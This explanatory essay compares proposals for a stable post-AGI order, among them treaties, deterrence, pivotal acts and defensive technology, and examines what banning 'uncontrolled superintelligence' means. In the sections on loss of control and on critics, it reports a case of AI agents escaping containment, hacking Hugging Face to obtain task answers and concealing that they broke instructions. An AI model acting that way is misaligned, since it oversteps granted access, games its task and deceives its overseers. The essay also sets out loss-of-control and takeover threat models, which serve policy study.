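# What Proposals for a Stable World After AGI Mean by Banning Uncontrolled Superintelligence

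## Superintelligence, control and the five kinds of proposal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across nearly all cognitive tasks. Many people who expect it soon also expect dangers such as states racing to own it, terrorists using it to design weapons, and humans losing control of it. Researchers, campaigners and a few legislators have therefore drawn up plans for a stabilizing order, meaning any lasting arrangement intended to keep the world safe from catastrophe once AGI is possible. This could be a treaty or a balance of threats between rival powers. The plans differ on who should run such an order, how much AI it should allow and whether it needs a central authority, but they all seem to ban building a superintelligence that no one controls. Whether they really share this ban depends on what "superintelligence" and "controls" mean, and neither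 word has a settled meaning.

### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ in what they compare the machine with. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult, measured with the cognitive test batteries that psychologists give to people. The AI systems of late 2025 could solve roughly half of those assessments. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object to the whole idea of AGI. They doubt that humans are general, which would make "everything a human can do" a poor measure of generality.

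The wording used to define AGI greatly affects forecasts of when it will arrive. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of this 69-year gap reflects a real difference, since full automation also requires employers to put the machines to work. But different phrasings of the same definition can still move the answers by ten to fifteen years. The expected start of a ban that begins "at AGI" therefore varies just as widely.

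Superintelligence (ASI), further up the scale, is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it in almost these words, as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of expert opinion, adopts Bostrom's definition. Other definitions set different thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for a prohibition, means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. A machine that beats every individual physicist, lawyer and programmer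 at their own trade could well be superintelligent by the Institute's definition but might fall short of DeepMind's, because ten thousand physicists who divide the work among themselves can do things that no single physicist can.

None of these definitions mentions control, but people often treat being uncontrollable as part of what superintelligence means. The actor Stephen Fry, whom Hardin quotes, says superintelligence would "by definition" be a power humans could neither understand nor control. Superintelligence may in fact prove uncontrollable. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers are not on track to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, before someone builds the first superintelligence. But that is a forecast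 about engineering, and it could be wrong. A rule against uncontrolled superintelligence would permit a controlled one if anybody learned how to make it, while a rule against all superintelligence would still forbid it.

### Three meanings of "uncontrolled"

The word "uncontrolled" can describe a machine, a project or an owner, and the remedies are different in each case.

When "uncontrolled" describes the machine, it means that no one can control the system. Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term "loss of control scenario" for AI that operates outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a much lower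 bar, under which developers lose control as soon as they can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does. Axios reported a 2026 incident in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, and they tried to hide it. The incident meets the lower bar because nobody was steering the agents as intended. Whether it meets the stricter definitions depends on whether anyone could still have stopped them.

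People can also lose control of AI without any system resisting them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system circumvents or opposes oversight, from passive loss, in which people hand important decisions to AI because their competitors do so or because they have come to trust it. A ban on building a particular machine does little to prevent passive loss, which can happen without any single machine that someone should have refused to build.

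An uncontrolled project is one that no outside authority supervises. A company might train a very large model in a warehouse without telling any authority. Its engineers may understand the model well and be able to switch it off at any moment, but no outsider can check. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treats unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt at superintelligence regardless of the builders' intent, so inspectors don't have to prove it.

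"Uncontrolled" can also mean that the wrong party controls the system. If a government laboratory builds superintelligence first and the AI obeys every order, a rival government would still see this as the disaster to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this danger as the counterpart to losing control. A state that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, while one that keeps control of a highly capable AI threatens the survival of its peers. They liken the sole possessor of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Which party counts as wrong depends on who is judging, so Washington and Beijing could sign the same sentence and each intend it to apply to the other.

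Solving one of these problems does not solve the rest. Better alignment would ease the fear of a machine that nobody can control, but it would increase the fear of a rival, because an obedient superintelligence is a far more useful weapon than a disobedient one. A national licensing office would stop secret projects at home but do nothing to reassure other countries. Political language tends to blur these distinctions. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said the purpose of the senator's American bill was to "stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". This combines a complaint about who owns the machines with a concern that humans cannot control them, which would apply almost as much if someone other than an oligarch built them.

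### Targets, proxies and training compute

However a proposal settles these questions, someone has to be able to tell when a developer has broken the rule, preferably before any harm is done. Traffic law has the same difficulty. Legislators want to stop dangerous driving, but a police officer cannot measure danger directly at the roadside. So besides making dangerous driving an offence, they set a blood-alcohol limit, which is 0.08 per cent in most American states. Dangerous driving is the target, and the alcohol level is a proxy, a measurable stand-in that an officer can check in advance. The proxy errs in both directions, catching the steady driver who is slightly over the limit and missing the exhausted one who has drunk nothing. Legislators accept these errors because the measurement is quick and hard to dispute.

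For AI, a ban might target systems able to disempower humanity. Testing for that ability directly is dangerous, because the only conclusive demonstration would be a system disempowering humanity. Drafters therefore look for proxies based on what a system can do, such as speeding up AI research, or on what went into making it.

Training compute is of the latter sort. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. An NVIDIA H100, the AI chip that Scher and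 colleagues use as their reference, performs about 990 trillion operations a second. At that speed, such a run would take a single chip some 3,200 years and ten thousand chips just under four months. A run of this size is hard to hide because it needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

A numerical limit also prevents disputes over what a term means. Scher and colleagues point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. If the treaty had instead banned "excessively destructive" tests, each side could have kept disputing whether the other's tests fit that description.

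Unlike a blood alcohol limit, a fixed compute limit grows more permissive over time. The same amount of alcohol impairs a driver about as much today as it did in 1974, but programmers keep finding more efficient methods, so the same amount of compute yields more capability every year. Genewein and colleagues put the gain at roughly a factor of three a year, and cite higher estimates. At that rate, a level of performance that takes 10^26 FLOP of training today would take less than 4 × 10^24 in three years.

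### Why the wording now has consequences

These questions had little practical effect until legislators began to propose bans. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would permanently prohibit superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). In the same month more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban put forward by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Neither bill is likely to become law soon, but the wording of the American one has already drawn criticism. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that,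 on the sponsors' own description of current models, the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories have already built. The complaint has some force because AI now surpasses experts at a number of tasks. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. They also list the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes, with draft repairs, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. "Smarter than humans" was clear enough when no machine could do such things, but a court would now have to decide at how many tasks an AI must surpass humans, and by how wide a margin.

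### Who would act, and by what means

A national law binds one country, and a stabilizing order has to hold against everybody. The proposals for one fall into five kinds.

A pivotal act is a single action, usually carried out with advanced AI, that prevents anyone else from building catastrophic AI. The actor is whoever first has a system powerful and steerable enough to do this, which could be a government or a single company. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, has long used destroying the world's AI chips as a stand-in for such an act.

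Treaty proposals rely on states to bind themselves and inspect one another. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the training of new models and tracks AI chips.

Deterrence does not require a signed agreement. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime modelled on nuclear deterrence, states watch each other's AI projects and threaten to sabotage any bid for unilateral dominance, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks on a training run to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues, who describe the regime, believe that the AI powers are already in roughly this position.

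Existential security differs from the other kinds of proposal because it describes a condition and leaves the method largely open. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for a state of the world in which the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. The actor is humanity as a whole, which would have to build institutions and maintain them for a very long time.

Defensive technology relies on inventors and their funders. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, named this approach d/acc. He wants to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as secure software and protection against pandemics, so that a hostile actor with powerful AI has fewer weaknesses to exploit.

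A plan can combine more than one of these. Hendrycks and colleagues pair deterrence with efforts to keep AI chips and the most capable models away from terrorists. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, reject early support for defenders, licensing and a joint international AI project as alternatives to their treaty. The only solution they accept is to prevent superintelligence until the catastrophic risks have been dealt with.

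## Whether every proposal really contains the ban

Scher and colleagues start with a ban. A bolder claim is that every other proposal leads to one, wherever it starts. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, comes close to this claim in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He argues that no state has an interest in anybody developing a technology that no one can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. Mowshowitz (2026) reaches the claim by elimination in *Being Against Handoverism*. He writes that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he has seen to letting AI systems take charge of the world is either no better or would collapse.

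Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A single superintelligence that no one can control, built anywhere on earth, could undo any stabilizing order.
2. Once it existed, people could neither defend themselves against it nor reverse what it had done.
3. So an order that is to last must prevent anyone from building one.

"Uncontrolled" here describes the machine, whoever owns it.

### One machine against the world

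The word "anywhere" makes the argument very demanding. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't make others stop too, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

A single superintelligence might not be able to overturn everything, because by the time it appears it may have to contend with many other AI systems that are nearly as capable and work for somebody else. The premise that it could is most convincing if it faces only unaided humans. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a long-standing opponent of such restrictions, argued in 2023 that if an ill-intentioned person could build an evil AGI, large and well-funded groups could build specialised systems to take it down.

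Whether they could do so in time depends on how quickly a small lead grows. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Vitalik Buterin distinguished three cases. If every AI grows exponentially, a laboratory that is 20 per cent ahead remains 20 per cent ahead. If growth is faster than exponential, the lead widens. In the simplest model of this kind, dx/dt = kx², the growth rate rises in proportion to capability x, and a laboratory that starts 20 per cent ahead is three times as capable as its rival by the time the rival's capability has quadrupled. Buterin's worst case is a sudden step, such as the discovery of nanotechnology or of a way to multiply computing power by a hundred, after which the discoverer finds all the other improvements before anyone else.

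LeCun's defenders have a reasonable chance in the exponential case and a poor one in the others. Nobody knows which case to expect, so the premise has to be weakened to the claim that one uncontrolled superintelligence *might* undo the order. Whether that weaker claim is enough depends on whether people could recover.

### No defence and no way back

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues at MIRI (2025) argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level, and that a superintelligence would substantially surpass people in economic, scientific and military ability. They point to the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. They also expect a superintelligence to pursue its own goals, very probably the wrong ones.

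The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that people still run chess, a fiercely competitive game, even though programs play it vastly better than any human. Nielsen notes that the machines show no sign of taking over the world championship. This refutes the idea that the more intelligent party always ends up in charge. But it is much weaker evidence about a system that can earn money, write software and persuade people, because a chess program has no goals outside the game.

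Browne's comparison with nuclear weapons explains why reversal might be so difficult. He expects superintelligent AI to be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, none of which a warhead can do. Copying alone would spoil most plans for recovery, since a government that had destroyed the right data centre would still not know whether other copies remained.

### From danger to prevention

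Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because something can be well worth preventing but impossible to prevent, or preventable only by means nobody should accept. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports restraint in principle, because a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably use a good deal of it. The hard questions it raises are whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice, above all between countries.

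Nielsen is more hopeful that societies can give things up. They have abandoned or restricted asbestos, DDT and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, even where very profitable industries depended on them. Those precedents are only partly reassuring, because cheating on an AI agreement might give a country a decisive advantage over everyone who had kept to it, while continuing to use CFCs only gave a country cheaper refrigerators.

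Prevention can also take weaker forms than a ban. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen belong to a group of six who want to slow the arrival of superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they would spread its development over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one, so that society has time to solve the problems it brings. If the danger comes from building superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, developing it slowly enough would avoid the danger without a ban. The conclusion should therefore be that a lasting order must prevent *uncontrolled* superintelligence, whether by a ban or by other means.

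### What d/acc says about superintelligence

Defensive technology is the hardest case for the claim that every proposal contains a ban, because its supporters expect dangerous things to exist and try to make them survivable. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) also strongly dislikes slowing technology down, and thinks even a decade's delay would be extremely harmful.

Buterin nevertheless makes an exception for AI, which he sees as a new kind of mind that could displace humans as the dominant species. A climate disaster, an artificial pandemic or a nuclear war would leave parts of civilisation to rebuild from, but a superintelligence that turned against humanity might leave no survivors. So the best-known advocate of defence accepts something very close to both premises. He describes a long programme of defensive work, including hardened operating systems and cryptographic proofs of identity,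 but concedes that none of it yet deals with superintelligence.

He then considers who might be trusted to build it. In nine small online polls, he asked whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolised by a particular kind of body with a ten-year head start. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. People who answer Buterin's polls are not a representative sample, but the result was the same whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. The closest he comes to a ban in the essay is to wonder whether agreements to ban extremely advanced AI research outright, perhaps with an exception for biomedical AI, might be more popular than licensing schemes if governments also required the permitted models to be open source. He asks only about popularity and does not answer the question.

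He also doubts that a balance among many competing AIs would hold by itself. He cites Ethereum, whose community tries to keep any one program from running more than half of the network. The share of the dominant program, Prysm, fell from above 70 per cent to under 45, but only because people worked at it. Once AIs are stronger than people, he argues, no outside force remains to restore the balance. He doubts that a prohibition could last for ever either, because he expects someone to build superintelligence eventually unless a world government can stop every small group with a few graphics chips. Instead of a ban, he prefers that people merge with the machines gradually, first through tools that keep a human involved at each step, and later through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps by uploading minds.

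### The soft pause

Critics in AI safety replied that this programme needed half a century, while AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) accepted this criticism and admitted that he had proposed nothing to slow harmful technology down, apart from a vague call not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

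He now offered legal liability as the milder remedy. Courts could hold users, deployers and developers responsible for harm an AI causes. More unusually, they could also hold the owners of any equipment it hijacks in the process responsible. That would give almost everyone with a server or a laboratory a reason to secure it.

If Buterin became convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would choose a "soft pause", the ability to cut worldwide computing power by about 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years at a critical moment. Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* reproduces the passage. One way would be to put a trusted chip into every piece of industrial AI hardware, so that the hardware would run only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them non-military. The signatures would work for every device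 or for none. This all-or-nothing rule matters to Buterin because he thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause a catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own from safety rules.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes ten thousand H100 chips just under four months. It would take more than three years on a tenth of those chips, and about 32 years on a hundredth, so a developer whose own supply shrank that much could not finish it within the pause. Other developers might do better, because chips sold before the scheme began would have no lock. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Better training methods would also help developers make do with fewer chips. If efficiency kept tripling every year, it would rise ninefold in two years and nearly offset a tenfold reduction in chips, although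 research would presumably slow down with fewer chips for experiments.

Buterin calls liability and the pause stopgaps, since a laptop five years from now can probably do what a supercomputer does today. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that when one critic called the pause naive without military enforcement, Buterin agreed that it was a daunting task and replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. He has kept to the idea since, disagreeing with Senator Sanders's call to stop AI data centres and again preferring the ability to cut computing power by 90 to 99 per cent, according to Basu (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*.

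By November 2026, when AI was, in his words, "proving the Riemann Hypothesis", Vitalik Buterin was arguing mainly against a different plan, which the writer Scott Alexander had defended and calls Plan C. In it, safety-minded companies race ahead, pause together just short of superintelligence, make their system safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts in practice to the same thing as a nationalist race, because in each case people who think they are the good side build the dangerous machine first. His alternative, as EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarises it, is publicly available models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders, and it does not include a prohibition either.

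### Drexler's well-prepared world

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, goes further than Buterin and disputes the premises. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that superhuman ability does not have to come as a single agent with its own goals. Developers could supply it as a large collection of services, each limited to its task, much as a company buys legal advice from one firm and engineering from another. He thinks a world that had already used such services to build security at a superintelligent level would not be vulnerable to a rogue superintelligent agent that arrived later.

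Drexler combines this with an argument about shared gains. Suppose a country produces a fifth of the world's output and AI multiplies that output by twenty. If the country keeps its share, it becomes twenty times richer. Seizing everyone else's share would multiply its wealth by five again, but would risk a war in which it could lose everything. Drexler hopes that governments that understand this arithmetic will prefer a safe and very large gain to a gamble on a larger one.

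Drexler's proposal contains no ban on uncontrolled superintelligence. It strongly favours one way of building AI over another, but nothing in it stops a developer from building the kind of agent Drexler would rather avoid. The prospect of shared gains may calm governments, but it does little to restrain a careless company or a fanatic. More importantly, his defence works only if it is in place before an uncontrolled superintelligence appears. The proposal therefore depends on someone delaying that superintelligence until the defence is ready, or on luck.

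### Whether defence is enough

Scher and colleagues accept that people manage most dangerous technologies by building defences, but they argue that this will not be enough here. They argue that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker so heavily that defence is not practicable. Even where defenders would win in the long run, attackers may be ahead for a time. For instance, AI could become able to attack critical software before anyone has used AI to harden all of it. Superintelligence may also make new classes of weapon possible, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. They consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

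The chance that at least one threat succeeds grows with the number of threats. If ten new threats appeared and defenders had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each, they would have only about a 35 per cent chance of stopping all ten. That figure assumes that the threats are independent, but in practice defences overlap. To release an engineered disease, an AI without hands must break into a laboratory's systems or persuade somebody to help, so good computer security and a sceptical public also protect against disease.

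Biology is a less clear-cut example than it seems. In his 2025 essay, Buterin imagines an epidemic in 2042. The makers of pocket air testers update them to recognise the virus as soon as scientists have its genetic sequence, and open instructions for making a vaccine are expected within weeks. Indoor filtration is already widespread, and when about 60 per cent of people also take basic precautions, each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. The story proves nothing, but it shows how a cheap attack could fail. However, it involves only one virus, and a superintelligence could release several at once, chosen to evade the air testers.

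The argument from the window is harder to answer. AI that finds holes in software can also draft the repairs, as it has done for the Linux kernel, but a repair protects nobody until the owner of the machine installs it, and an attacker needs only one hole left open. Buterin's more general hope is that each generation of technology repairs the damage done by the last, as happened with the ozone layer and urban smog. In those cases people had decades of visible damage to learn from, but if the first failure is final, there will be no next generation of technology to repair it.

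The window justifies only a delay, though, lasting as long as the hardening takes. A lasting ban needs the stronger claim that some attacks will always beat every defence, which Scher and colleagues support with likelihoods and possible examples. On this point, they and Buterin are closer than they look. He wants a way to gain one or two years at the critical moment, and they think even five might not be enough.

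### Those who reject the ban

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the picture of AI that this dispute assumes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because institutions take time to adapt. They also distinguish intelligence from power. A system that excels on every test may still be able to do only what people have given it access to do, and engineers have many ordinary ways of limiting that access, such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks of any origin. They argue that trying to keep AI in a few hands creates single points of failure, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

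The central question is whether an AI can acquire power that nobody gave it. The OpenAI agents that escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face gained access nobody had granted them, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor. The two could fairly reply that this was an ordinary security failure, of a kind that better engineering can fix. The incident doesn't show what would happen with a system far more capable than its guards.

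Others accept that superintelligence is dangerous but still want it built, so they reject the ban. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk to humanity's existence. It argues that only two forces drive AI progress, the steady improvement of chips and the current flood of investment. A pause would end the investment, and investors would be slow to return, so a temporary ban could easily become a very long one. This is a fair warning to anyone who promises a brief halt. But if superintelligence is as valuable as wolajacy believes, investors would have strong reason to return once someone had shown how to build it safely. The comparison also depends heavily on what counts as a moderate risk, and Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction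 unacceptable.

### A prohibition or an outcome

All five kinds of proposal aim to avoid uncontrolled superintelligence, but they do not share a prohibition. If a company starts training a model that its own engineers doubt they can control, the consequences depend on the proposal. Under the MIRI treaty, the company breaks the rules on the first day if the run is above the limit, whatever the engineers think. Under MAIM, the deterrence regime, it breaks no rule, but a rival state may sabotage the run. Under d/acc, it can continue until the model causes harm and somebody sues, or until the international bodies withhold their signatures, which stops everyone's machines at once. The critics who reject the ban fall outside even this limited agreement, since Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that uncontrolled superintelligence is a realistic danger and wolajacy would accept some risk of it.

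| Kind of proposal | What it does about uncontrolled superintelligence | By what means |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | Forbids it, by force | One actor makes it impossible for anyone else to build it |
| Treaty | Forbids it until the catastrophic risks have been dealt with | States limit training and research and inspect one another |
| Deterrence (MAIM) | Deters it | Rivals threaten to sabotage the project |
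| Existential security | Requires that the risk stay low, without choosing among the four responses | Left open |
| Defensive technology | Outpaces it; in Buterin's fallback, also postpones it | Inventors strengthen defences; a soft pause adds one to two years |

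## Banning everyone else's project

The oldest version of the ban is the pivotal act, in which one group uses its own AI to stop everyone else's AI projects. Under this version, whether a project may go ahead depends on who runs it.

### What makes an act pivotal

In *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, Yudkowsky deliberately limits the term to actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. He worries that people will otherwise stretch it to cover whatever research they already wanted to do. He compares the situation to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, until a good or a bad ace turns up. Raising the share of good aces from 10 per cent to 90 would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a good ace from 50 per cent to 51 would be very welcome, but it would leave the game much the same. Curing cancer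 or proving the Riemann hypothesis would not count as pivotal either.

Some pivotal acts would not ban rival projects. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at ten thousand times normal speed, so that they do about 27 years of alignment work in a day. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), however, Yudkowsky focuses on acts that stop other people from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", in which microscopic machines find and destroy graphics processing units, the chips used to train most AI models, all over the world.

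He chose this example partly because he does not recommend it, since machines that search the whole planet for chips would be needlessly hard to align. He thinks every known pivotal act is politically unmentionable, but if this one outrages people, he can tell them he isn't proposing it. He calls it a mild overestimate of the power that the real task would take. He also uses it to test alignment schemes, and argues that many fail once somebody asks whether they could align a system able to shut down every GPU in the world.

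Yudkowsky rejects two gentler courses, building only weak AI and having all the leading developers hold back together. He argues that a careful laboratory's weak, harmless AI would not stop Facebook's researchers from destroying the world six months later, and that an AI strong enough to stop them would no longer be harmless. Joint restraint, in his view, would only postpone the disaster unless progress in both hardware and software halted completely worldwide. GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects five more actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. In 2022 he saw no way for everyone to retreat to safe, weak systems.

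### One use, then time to think

MIRI (2017) had described the surrounding plan in an appeal to donors, working backwards from a good outcome. In chronological order, the steps are:

1. A project gains a technical lead large enough to leave time for safety work. It has tight security and trustworthy leaders, and its developers understand in detail how their system solves problems.
2. It builds an aligned AGI with the bare minimum of capabilities for the job, since MIRI expects every extra capability to make alignment harder.
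3. The AGI carries out a small set of science and engineering tasks, which produce a technology that can end the immediate danger.
4. A stable period follows, in which people can improve their judgement and learn to align fully autonomous AGI.
5. Humanity then decides what it wants its long-run future to be.

The first three steps are meant to lead to the fourth. MIRI thought that anyone who made irreversible decisions about the future under severe time pressure would get them catastrophically wrong. It described this plan as the most likely route to success and thought anything from a small start-up to a multinational collaboration could carry it out. It did not believe that any existing project met the conditions.

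The third step may not be a one-time act. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, written after the release of GPT-5, asks what would stop people from building new GPUs after somebody burned the old ones. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, makes the same objection and expects the race to restart the next day. Burning GPUs was never Yudkowsky's actual proposal, but any act that left engineers with their knowledge and factories would face the same difficulty. The group would have to become a permanent police force that keeps watching and is ready to strike again, so it would also have to keep its AI.

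### The same machine under two owners

Suppose two laboratories build identical, equally well-aligned AGIs, and one finishes a month earlier. If the first laboratory burns all GPUs, it destroys the second's safe project along with the reckless ones, and also the chips that hospitals and weather forecasters use. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI that no one can control, but his example would enforce a ban on any AGI project outside the acting group, using the builder's identity as a proxy for whether the AI can be controlled.

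This proxy appeals to the group that applies it because the group knows which project is its own, whereas finding out whether another group's AI is aligned might take years. But if the group wrongly trusts its own system, the rule exempts a misaligned AI that it should have stopped.

The exemption is hard to avoid, because the enforcer may need the capability that it forbids. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the builders would have to run a system that could kill everybody but was designed not to, which he compares to a nuclear core that melts down unless people actively keep it safe. He would accept an AGI that could carry out the task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, though he thinks that anyone who got that far could probably bring the risk below 5 per cent with slightly more effort. Someone convinced that the alternative is near-certain extinction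 could reasonably take such odds, but the group would be taking them on behalf of everyone else without asking, and most of those people would not share that conviction.

The acting group's project would also be uncontrolled in another sense, because no outside authority would supervise it. Outsiders would probably see it as uncontrolled in the third sense too, with the wrong party in charge. If the group's AI melted a foreign government's data centres, learning that the AI was obeying orders would do little to reassure that government.

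Unequal rules sometimes work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons while its other members renounce them, and most of the world has signed it. But those other members agreed to the inequality and knew which five states were exempt. A pivotal act has neither safeguard, since the group that acts first chooses itself. A rule that binds every party equally avoids having to choose an exempt party, but it needs some other means of enforcement.

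### Critch's objection

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) argues that merely planning such an act does harm, years before anyone can carry it out. He is referring to laboratories' plans to use AGI to hack their competitors, destroy the competitors' hardware with tiny robots, shut them down through mass media campaigns, or threaten to do such things.

Such a laboratory would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Critch expects them to work badly with other institutions and, as the team grows, to start distrusting one another. Once they had a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them. Staff who moved to other companies would reveal the plan, and those companies would fear for their property and even their physical safety. They would then take more risks to develop the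 technology first.

*Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* makes the last point more precise with a small game. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. If either races, everyone dies with probability *p*. If they survive, one of them builds a friendly AI and immediately controls all other AI development, as it would after a pivotal act. Extinction is worth −1 to each developer and the status quo is worth 0. Winning is worth more than losing, and losing is better than extinction.

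If winning is worth 1 and losing −0.5, a developer who races alone can expect (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, which is better than the status quo when *p* is below 50 per cent. If both race, each wins half the time and can expect 0.25(1 − *p*) − *p*, which is worse than the status quo when *p* is above 20 per cent. Between 20 and 50 per cent, each will race although both would be better off if neither did. A developer who expects the other to race always does better by racing too, because the winner shuts down the loser's project and so a second racer adds no risk. This range narrows as the value of losing approaches that of winning, and disappears if the two are equal, so how strongly a pivotal act encourages racing depends on how bad each side thinks a world run by the other would be.

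Critch accepts much of the reasoning behind pivotal acts, including that AGI could cause human extinction and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. He denies that the first group must therefore destroy the others' hardware. A company on the way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first, and it can show these to influential outsiders who didn't believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate everyone.

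Critch wants humanity to develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AGI developers planning to build and use them. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he imagines several states and companies each putting in place part of a system that includes a much more secure internet and a network of pulse devices that shut down machines running rogue AI. The ban would then apply to rogue systems regardless of who built them, and no single developer would enforce it.

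### The replies

Yudkowsky answered that this was just as frightening, and vaguer. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. He asked who would control the force used against them, and whether that body would stay friendly to its own citizens. He wrote that he had chosen to talk about burning GPUs to be frank that such things are scary. His questions are fair, and Critch's sketch does not answer them. But they apply just as much to a pivotal act, where whoever built the AI would control the force.

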